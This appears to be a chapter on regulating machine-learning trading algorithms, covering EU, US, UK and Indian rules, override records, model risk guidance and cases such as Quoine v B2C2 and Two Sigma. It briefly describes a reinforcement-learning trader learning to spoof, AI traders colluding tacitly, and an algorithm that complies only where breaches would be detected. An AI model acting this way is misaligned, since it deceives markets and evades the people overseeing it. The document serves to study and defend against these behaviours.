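Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes models that banks use to score an individual's credit, but ESMA confirms that it does not currently include AI-based algorithmic trading. Article 14 therefore does not require human oversight of trading models, even those that trade billions of euros of shares.

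This could change, because the list is reviewed every year. Trading systems that deal directly with the public, such as the agents that retail brokers offer, may already fall under the Act's lighter transparency rules. Customers would have to be told that they were dealing with AI, but the agent would not have to explain its trades.

While the AI Act was still a draft, Azzutti and colleagues proposed adapting its approach to trading, with requirements that increased with the risk of each application and covered each system from design to use. MiFID II already requires much of this, including testing, approval, monitoring and annual review. The AI Act would mainly add an explicit duty to make the output interpretable to the people in charge.

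### The United States and India

American rules focus on the broker that connects an algorithm to the market. The SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires this broker to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight. The case depended on Knight's missing controls, and the reasons for individual orders hardly mattered.

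When a hedge fund trades through a broker, the market access rule applies directly to the broker, not the fund. The broker has to apply the limits, and can do so without knowing anything about the fund's model. A separate system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, lets American regulators follow an order in shares or options from its origin, through any changes, to its execution or cancellation. It records in detail what happened to the order, but not the reasons for it.

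FINRA comes closer to asking why an order was placed. Its 2015 guidance on supervising algorithmic trading, Regulatory Notice 15-09, suggests that firms keep a short description of each strategy so that supervisors and compliance staff can understand its intended function without first reading the code. For a learned algorithm, that description would be more useful than the code, because the code shows little of what the model has learned. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy to register as securities traders. Investigators therefore have someone to question, though that person may not know why a learned model placed a particular order.

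In 2015 the CFTC proposed rules for futures trading that would have let it inspect firms' source code without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly, and the CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020. Source code would have helped an investigator much more with a program like Knight's than with a neural network, for which the investigator would also need the weights, the inputs and probably the training data.

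In February 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued a circular on algorithmic trading by retail investors. It distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic is disclosed and replicable, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic users do not know and cannot replicate. Providers of black-box algorithms must register as research analysts and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again with a new report.

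This distinction is more about whether a method is secret than whether it is hard to understand. A simple strategy, such as buying any share that has risen for three days, is a black box if the provider keeps it secret. A neural network with published code and weights is arguably a white box, because anyone could run it and get the same orders, even though nobody could explain why it sent them. The rule protects customers from secret methods, but it would not necessarily identify the algorithms that supervisors find hardest to understand.

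Refitting is a problem here too. If new weights count as new logic, a provider who refits a model after each trading day would have to register it about 250 times a year. If they don't, the model could change a great deal under the same report. The report also covers the algorithm as a whole, so even India's rule does not require a reason for each order.

### Who intended a manipulation that a model learned?

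The reason for an order matters most when the trading looks manipulative. In spoofing, a common form of manipulation, a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they execute, to give a false impression of supply or demand. With a hand-coded algorithm, investigators can look for that intention in the instructions. In 2015, Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person convicted under the US ban on spoofing. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as decoys.

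A program that uses reinforcement learning could learn the same conduct without such a request. Suppose it is rewarded for profit and trains in a simulator alongside other algorithms that raise their prices when they see many buyers. In one trial, it has 1,000 shares to sell and happens to place an order to buy 20,000 shares just below the best price. The other algorithms raise their bids by a cent, and the program sells its 1,000 shares for $10 more than it otherwise would have, then cancels the large order. The higher profit makes it more likely to do this again. Its developers may not know that it has learned to spoof.

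Azzutti and colleagues warn that AI trading systems could manipulate markets even if no human intends it. They also warn of "tacit" collusion, in which systems learn to keep prices favourable to themselves without any agreement between their owners. They argue that attributing agency to AI can make trading harder for authorities to regulate, and conclude that existing legal safeguards have become obsolete.

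That conclusion is stronger for some laws than for others. The US ban on spoofing in futures markets applies to someone who bids or offers with the intent to cancel before execution, so a prosecutor has to find a person who had that intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Regulators can penalize a breach without proving that anyone meant to mislead, although EU criminal law on market abuse requires intent for serious cases. The order to buy 20,000 shares would therefore be a problem for a European firm whether a person or an algorithm came up with it.

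The European regulation has a narrow exception for conduct that the firm can show had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. A firm that cannot say why its algorithm placed an order will struggle to show a legitimate reason, even though it had no duty to record one in advance.

The danger also depends on how firms use machine learning. Where a model only makes forecasts and people wrote the order instructions, as at the firms the AFM studied, the program has little opportunity to invent a decoy. A program that trains only on recorded prices cannot learn that decoys work, because those prices do not react to its orders. The risk is greatest for programs that choose their own orders and train against other programs that respond to them.

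A firm also cannot claim ignorance for long. RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for signs of manipulation, with alerts ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. If the surveillance system flags a pattern of large orders that the trading program nearly always cancels, and a supervisor leaves the program running, the firm can no longer claim that nobody knew, and investigators could then examine the supervisor's decision.

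### Quoine v B2C2

Contract law raises a similar question about whose knowledge counts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and the trading firm B2C2 used a hand-coded program to trade on it. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some passwords, so its own market-making program lost access to outside prices and stopped supplying orders. With few orders left on the exchange, Quoine's system began closing positions that customers had opened with borrowed money, taking whatever price was available.

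When B2C2's program lacked market data, it offered ether, a cryptocurrency, at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each. That was about 250 times the market price of 0.04 bitcoin. The customers' accounts still bought 309 ether from B2C2, paying about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine's chief technology officer noticed the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it or should have known. Both programs had acted automatically, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so in 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered the programmer's state of mind from when the program was written until the trades took place. The programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin in case data ran out, but had not expected the program to trade with someone making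 a mistake or tried to exploit one. The majority therefore held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them, since its own terms said that filled orders were irreversible.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Anyone who saw a price 250 times the market rate would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

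Mance's dissenting test would be easier to apply to a learned algorithm because it requires only that somebody look at the result. The majority could examine the reasons for the price of 10 bitcoin because a programmer had chosen it. If a model had learned the price from data, a court might look instead at what people knew when they selected the data, set the limits or left the model running, but they might never have thought about such a trade.

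The case also shows a legal difference between stopping an algorithm and reversing its trades. A firm that cancels its own open orders affects nobody's completed trade. A reversal undoes a trade the other side has already made, so whoever orders it needs a contract or market rule that allows it, however obvious the error seems, and Quoine had neither.

### A rehearsal for the regulator's questions

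MiFID II gives firms considerable freedom to decide what counts as suitable controls or proper monitoring. Min and Borch point out that a firm could formally comply without doing much for market stability. Tyler Capital, the London firm that had once halted a working model because of a broken cable, judged itself by a higher standard, which its chief technology officer described to them as "What's the right thing to do? Let's codify it."

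In 2018 an American law firm ran an exercise for Tyler that simulated a trading disaster that eventually set off a market panic. A mock enforcement case followed, in which the lawyers asked the kind of searching questions a regulator would ask. Tyler had to account for its procedures and conduct as well as its software's behaviour.

The mock case makes the exercise unusual. An ordinary stress test can show that a limit blocks an order, but not whether staff can explain six months later who set the limit, why they chose that number, and what they were looking at when it was breached. Tyler's staff also used the exercise to look for weaknesses in how they organised their work, and made some monitoring procedures more formal.

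Min and Borch do not report the questions or Tyler's answers, so it is unclear how the firm explained trades its model had devised. The engineers had to loosen controls to stage the disaster, so the exercise is better evidence of how well Tyler can account for its procedures than of how likely such a failure is. Other firms could easily copy the method by picking one real override from the past year and having an outsider question the people involved.

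### What a defensible record of an override contains

No rule discussed here specifies what a firm should record when a supervisor overrides a learned algorithm. A good record would let an outsider reconstruct the decision from what people knew at the time. In the invented example below, a supervisor cuts an algorithm's positions after a sudden rise in its order rate.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
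| Times | Alert at 10:02:11, decision at 10:06:30, last sale confirmed at 10:21:05 |
| People | The trader proposed the cut and the risk officer approved it |
| Algorithm | Its code, the version of the weights, and a saved copy of the inputs |
| Evidence | Order rate four times the highest in testing; no errors found in the data |
| Judgement | Cause unknown; about a 20% chance of a fault |
| Stakes | About $20,000 to stop a sound algorithm; up to $180,000 if a faulty one carries on |
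| Action | Positions cut from $24 million to $12 million; new purchases blocked |
| Alternatives | Doing nothing was too risky; selling everything at once would have pushed prices down too far |
| Return to normal | After a successful replay, with the risk officer's approval |
| Review | Comparison with the shadow run at Friday's close |

A reviewer can use the figures for the stakes to check the supervisor's reasoning. Under the stopping rule, intervention was worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeded 20,000 / 200,000, or 10%, and the supervisor estimated it at 20%. A reviewer may think that estimate was too high, but can see that the decision followed from it. Even if the algorithm turns out to have been sound, the record shows that the decision was reasonable, although it cost money.

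"Cause unknown" is an acceptable entry in the firm's record, because a supervisor with four minutes to act will rarely know why a learned algorithm is behaving strangely. A regulator is more likely to trust that entry than a neat explanation added later. If staff consulted an attribution, they should save the one they saw, along with the method and settings that produced it. Otherwise, somebody could run several methods afterwards and keep the most flattering result.

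The record should also list the orders that followed from the override. A regulator's copy of the sales between 10:06 and 10:21 may identify only the algorithm, and this list connects those sales to the supervisor's decision. If the supervisor also released an order that a limit had blocked, the record needs to include the separate verification and authorisation that RTS 6 requires.

A supervisor should not have to fill in a long form while an algorithm is losing money. Software can automatically record the times, inputs, model version and orders. The supervisor can dictate a sentence or two about the evidence and the decision, then complete the rest within the hour, before later prices show whether the decision was right. Staff should also record decisions to leave a strangely behaving algorithm alone, because a regulator may ask about those too. They should add later findings as new, dated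 entries and leave the original wording unchanged.

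## How do model risk rules treat a model nobody can fully explain?

Trading rules deal mainly with orders and the controls around them. Bank regulators also publish guidance on the models themselves to reduce model risk, which is the chance of loss from using a wrong model or misusing a good one. For example, a bank might misuse a good model by fitting it to large companies and then using its forecasts to trade shares in small ones. The main American and British guidance doesn't ban models that nobody can explain. But opacity makes most of the usual checks harder, so the firm has to compensate with more testing, closer monitoring or smaller positions.

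### What replaced SR 11-7

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It made "effective challenge" a standard term for critical review of a model by people with the skill, independence and authority to force changes. Authority is especially important when the model is opaque, because developers can answer almost any objection by saying that the model may have found a pattern people haven't noticed. A validator can't disprove that, so they need the power to reject the model anyway.

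SR 11-7 also influenced firms it did not cover. According to the risk management website RiskTemplate (2026), insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies used it as a benchmark for their own rules because it was the most concrete document available.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, numbered SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, with much the same meaning, but has less force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

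The most important passage for opaque models concerns conceptual soundness, or whether a model's design makes sense. The agencies accept that examining the theory behind a model may be useful in some cases, while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical in others. A bank can therefore defend a neural network without an economic theory of why it works.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It covers a bank's neural network that forecasts share prices, but not a language-model agent that places orders. A program trained by reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the guidance doesn't define "agentic". The guidance also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so Knight Capital's order-splitting program would probably not count as a model.

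*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argued that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit generative AI but that doing so without a replacement was risky. The OCC partly filled that gap in November 2026 with a framework to help its examiners assess AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The framework extends to banks' market activities and links the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure, whatever the technology. By that standard, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

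Newsroom America describes the framework as a resource for examiners that sets no new expectations for banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April bulletin that announced SR 26-2, also said that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

### Which firms do the British rules cover?

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has two relevant statements. *Model risk management principles for banks* (PRA, 2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. SS5/18 (PRA, 2018) deals specifically with algorithmic trading and doesn't mention machine learning.

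| Guidance | Firms | Trading programs |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Models with a statistical, economic or financial basis, except generative and agentic AI |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Banks that the OCC supervises | Mainly generative and agentic AI |
| SS1/23 | UK banks, building societies and PRA-designated investment firms with approval to calculate capital using their own models | All models that inform business decisions |
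| SS5/18 | Firms under the PRA's algorithmic trading rules | Hand-coded and learned algorithms |

SS1/23 doesn't apply to the British branches of foreign banks. Neither statement covers a typical hedge fund or proprietary trading firm, which in Britain is regulated only by the FCA. Specialist firms, the heaviest known users of learned algorithms, are therefore mostly outside the most detailed guidance on models.

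### From listing to retirement

Suppose a British bank covered by both statements builds a neural network that forecasts the next-day returns of 500 shares. The bank first records the network in its inventory, with its purpose, owner, assumptions and known limitations. Nobody can list all the assumptions, because nobody knows everything the network has learned. The bank can instead record the network's operating boundaries, which the PRA defines as the range of data used to fit the model, including how the inputs moved together. The boundaries can therefore exclude unusual combinations of inputs that checks on each input's range would miss.

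The bank next rates the model's risk, which determines how often and how thoroughly staff check it. The rating combines the model's importance to the business with its complexity, and the PRA allows a bank to count poor interpretability as part of complexity. The bank should measure importance by the largest position the network is allowed to take. If the network usually holds $5 million but has a limit of $50 million, the rating should assume $50 million, because inspecting the network cannot rule out that it will use the whole limit.

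The model then goes to a validator, who can't follow the network's reasoning and so must rely largely on tests. The most useful test uses data the developers have never seen. Suppose a worthless model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers can try 20 unrelated versions on the same data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An independent validator can keep the chance at 5%, without understanding the model, by withholding the data and allowing only one attempt.

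SS1/23 requires validators to be independent of the developers, and SS5/18 requires a separate team to test trading algorithms. The American agencies now put less weight on organisational structure and more on the rigour of the review. That gives small teams some flexibility, but it also makes it easier for a reviewer who works closely with the developer to allow a second attempt at passing.

The PRA also expects banks to compare a model with a challenger, an alternative model that does the same job, where this is practical. Suppose the network has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 in the test and a simple regression has 1.3. If their returns are equally volatile and have a correlation of 0.8, the network's lead would be two standard errors above zero only after

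(2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) / 0.2)² = 40 years

The bank can't show in a reasonable time that the network is better, so it has a good case for using the regression, which is easier to supervise. JP Morgan and BlackRock gave up neural networks that were hard to explain. If the bank still prefers the network, it can keep the regression running in the background. Staff then have a reason to investigate when the two models disagree sharply, and they can switch to the regression if they withdraw the network.

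Stress tests are harder to interpret for a network than for a regression. A regression's forecast changes steadily as its inputs change, so a validator who tests it with volatility at 20% and 40% knows roughly what it will do at 30%. A network might do something quite different between those values. The validator can't test every combination of inputs, because 100 inputs with three levels each have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations, and so has to search for harmful cases, as Deza and colleagues did with their stock-trading network.

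Before the network can trade, SS5/18 requires a named owner, successful tests, and approval from the trading desk, risk managers and other control staff. The approvers must consider severe but plausible conditions as well as normal ones. The bank must also have limits on order size, position size and message rate, a control for stale data, and a kill switch that a person has to reset before trading resumes. It must test the switch periodically, including its speed.

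Position limits are the most reliable substitute for understanding a model. If a bank's network can hold at most $10 million of shares, and the shares fall 20% before the bank can sell, the loss is $2 million, whatever the reason for the purchase. The bank can raise the limit as live results accumulate. But ten networks with $10 million limits could all buy the same shares and lose $20 million in the same fall. Staff who could read the models might notice that they all relied on one pattern. With opaque models, the bank has to compare their positions and cap the combined holding.

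Once the network is trading, the bank compares the network's results with thresholds it set beforehand. SS1/23 also requires the bank to analyse how well overrides have performed, and to treat repeated adjustments for the same problem as a possible sign of a flawed model. If supervisors have halved the network's positions before each of the last six interest rate announcements, the bank should refit the network to handle announcements or bar it from trading around them.

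The two British statements are hard to apply together to a model that updates itself. SS5/18 treats any variation of an algorithm, such as a regional version, as a new algorithm that needs separate testing and approval. If a bank refits a network every night, this rule would require a new approval every day. SS1/23 is more practical because it requires tests of material changes, including those that build up over time, by comparing the model's output before and after with actual outcomes. The PRA also warns firms in SS5/18 not to split a large change into small ones that get lighter tests, a risk similar to the one ESMA saw in repeated recalibration.

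The bank may retire the network because its forecasting accuracy has fallen below the agreed threshold, without knowing why it fell. That is a good enough reason to stop using the network, but the replacement may have the same flaw. Validators can check by running the replacement on data from the period when the old network failed. The PRA expects the inventory to include retired models, and the bank should also remove the old code from its servers, which Knight failed to do.

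### What the FCA found at trading firms

The firms outside the PRA's guidance still have to comply with RTS 6. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined how well a sample of proprietary trading firms did so. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that the review covered ten firms and that their compliance varied significantly.

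The firms had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, especially in their self-assessments and validation, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025). Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* also reports material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing procedures and market abuse surveillance. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the regulator had used attestations, or formal assurances from a firm, with two of the ten firms to make sure they made progress.

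Ten firms are too few to show how common such weaknesses are. But poor testing is a greater concern at a firm that uses opaque models, because the firm must rely mainly on testing when it cannot fully explain how a model works.

### How a developer changed Two Sigma's models

A supervisor needs the power to change a model to correct it, but someone can also misuse that power, as happened at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm that trades on computer models. SR 11-7 never applied to Two Sigma because it is not a bank. The SEC relied instead on the duties of investment advisers, which include supervising staff and having adequate written procedures.

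In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that Two Sigma's staff knew by March 2019 that employees could make unapproved changes to some models' parameters, the numbers that control how a model behaves. The firm did not fix the problem until August 2023. It agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle the case.

By then a developer had made unauthorised changes. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises a separate complaint filed that September, which alleges that the developer secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The developer had told Two Sigma that the models produced unique forecasts. According to the complaint, the changes made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models and earned the developer millions of dollars in extra pay. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC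 Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reported that federal prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day and described the developer as a fugitive. No court had ruled on the allegations at that time.

Copied forecasts can harm a fund even if they are accurate, because they undo its diversification. If two unrelated strategies each gain or lose about $10 million in a typical year, together they typically gain or lose about $14 million. If the second strategy copies the first, the figure rises to $20 million.

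The changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended. Some funds and accounts earned about $165 million less than they otherwise would have, and Two Sigma repaid that money. Others earned over $400 million more. Clients as a group therefore gained at least $235 million. Anyone who monitored only total profit would have had no reason to object, even though the gains did not help the clients whose funds earned less.

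### Controls on the people who intervene

Two Sigma's problem was partly technical, since a rule requiring approval has little effect if staff can change a model without approval. The software that runs the model should reject any parameters without a recorded approval. A firm can also calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's parameter file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare the live model's fingerprint with the approved one every morning. Staff can run this check without understanding the model, and it could have revealed an unapproved change within a day, whereas the alleged changes at Two Sigma went on for 21 months.

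The person who proposes a change should not approve it. An approver who can't interpret the parameters can still judge their effect by running the old and new versions on the same recent data and comparing the positions. The approver should also compare the new positions with those of the firm's other models. That comparison might have exposed the alleged copying.

One person should be able to halt an algorithm, cancel its orders or lower its limits, because requiring a second person would make halts too slow. Raising a limit, changing parameters, restarting the algorithm or disabling a signal should require two people. Disabling a signal is included because it can make the algorithm trade more, even though it sounds cautious.

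SS5/18 already requires something similar for limits. A firm has to list each control's current setting, who can change it, and the values it can take without further authorisation. If the limits run on the trading desk's own systems, the firm also needs a policy on who may alter them on the risk managers' instructions.

People should not be able to edit the logs that record their actions. If a developer can edit both a model and the log of changes to it, the log is no protection against that developer.

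Temporary changes also need an expiry date. In March 2020, Citigroup's London staff loosened the threshold for suspending trading. If that change had expired after a month, the old threshold would have returned unless somebody had argued for keeping the new one.

When an override expires, a loosened limit can safely tighten again automatically. But if a supervisor has halved an algorithm's positions, an automatic return to normal could make it buy millions of dollars of shares while nobody is watching. In that case, somebody should have to decide what to do when the override expires, and the positions should stay as they are until then.

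A later review checks whether each override was justified and still has a purpose. SS1/23 sets out such a process for what the PRA calls post-model adjustments, which include overrides of a model's output. Someone independent reviews the reasoning and the data, and the bank reports results with and without the adjustment, much like a shadow run. For important models, an appropriate senior person or committee has to approve the adjustment. This process suits an override that lasts for weeks, but the review of an urgent override has to come afterwards.

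Reviewers should look for patterns across many overrides, because the profit or loss on a single override is mostly luck, and a pattern is easier to fix than one bad decision. For example, one supervisor may keep cutting positions after losses, or several may keep correcting the same model.

### Hall's warning about deep trading agents

Even a firm with good controls might misjudge what its model has learned. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech, considers what could happen if neural networks began to choose and carry out their own trading strategies. Jonathan Hall, a former trader, was then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. The speech gave Hall's own views about a possible future, and Hall said that trading firms were cautious about neural networks at the time.

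Hall imagined two algorithms. The first, Val, estimates what a share is worth and trades when the price differs. It might be accurate for years and still fail when conditions change suddenly. A tiny change in prices could also switch it from buying to heavy selling, and a person would find it extremely difficult to tell whether this was an error or a response to something important. If many firms adopted similar algorithms because they performed well, the algorithms would make mistakes at the same time.

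The second, Flo, predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and so make a shock worse. It could behave normally until a shock arrived, so ordinary monitoring might never reveal the problem. Hall also cited a simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which AI traders that had not been told to collude earned, in some conditions, profits almost as high as a cartel's.

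To reduce these dangers, Hall proposed training such algorithms extensively and testing them in a sandbox, a simulated market where they trade against other learning programs. Stress tests should measure losses, use deliberately difficult cases and look for hidden tendencies to amplify shocks. The tests should continue after launch, because a model that keeps learning can change. In live trading, managers should watch constantly for erratic behaviour. The algorithm should have strict risk limits built in, and a separate kill switch.

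Hall also suggested training algorithms to follow the regulator's rulebook, and testing whether they actually comply or only avoid detection. That would be difficult, because an algorithm that only avoids detection would also comply in every test where a breach would be detected. The sandbox has a similar weakness, because it can show how Flo behaves with the programs the sandbox's designers included, but real competitors may react differently.

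Hall's more immediate proposal was to use deep learning to find trading signals and then trade on them with simpler, more predictable algorithms. Hall understood that some firms already did this. The approach works best if people can write the signal as a readable rule. If the simple algorithm needs a new forecast from the neural network every second, the orders become more predictable but the forecasts remain opaque.

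Hall was stricter than the American agencies about explanations. Methods such as Shapley values produce a simplified account of a network, and networks that differ in important ways can have the same account. A manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is therefore responsible for whatever the simplification leaves out. This gives managers a good reason to prefer simple models, but it doesn't help them understand complex ones.

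### Can testing stand in for an explanation?

Supporters of testing point out that it measures what a model does, which is what makes or loses money. An explanation can be wrong, and even a correct one doesn't make a forecast accurate. Most firms in the AFM's 2022 study took this view, arguing that regulators should judge an algorithm by its orders. SR 26-2 is fairly close to this view because it lets a bank rely on comparisons with other models when theory is of little help.

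The main objection is that tests cover only the conditions somebody tried. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent stress tests, each representing one day of trading, without a serious failure. The bank can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 days, which still allows a failure about every 16 months. To rule out a rate above one failure in ten years at the same confidence, the bank would need about 7,500 clean tests. The calculation also assumes that future days will resemble the simulated ones, which is least likely in a crisis.

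An explanation can help with conditions that nobody has tested. A supervisor who knows that a model bets that sharp price rises will reverse can foresee losses in a long boom, even if the test data included no boom.

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide. They recognise that current explanation methods have serious shortcomings, and that strict demands for explainability could keep banks from using better models. They suggest that regulators could accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance if the bank properly assesses and manages the risks. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, they propose restricting which risks the models can cover or setting a minimum for the result.

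A minimum capital requirement protects a bank much as a position limit does, because both cap the damage from a mistake that no test has revealed. Testing can therefore better replace explanation when positions are small and results arrive quickly. A high-speed firm with tight limits collects thousands of results a day and can survive an unexpected loss. A bank that holds large positions for months gets few results and could lose a great deal before they reveal a fault, so it has more reason to insist on a model its staff can explain.
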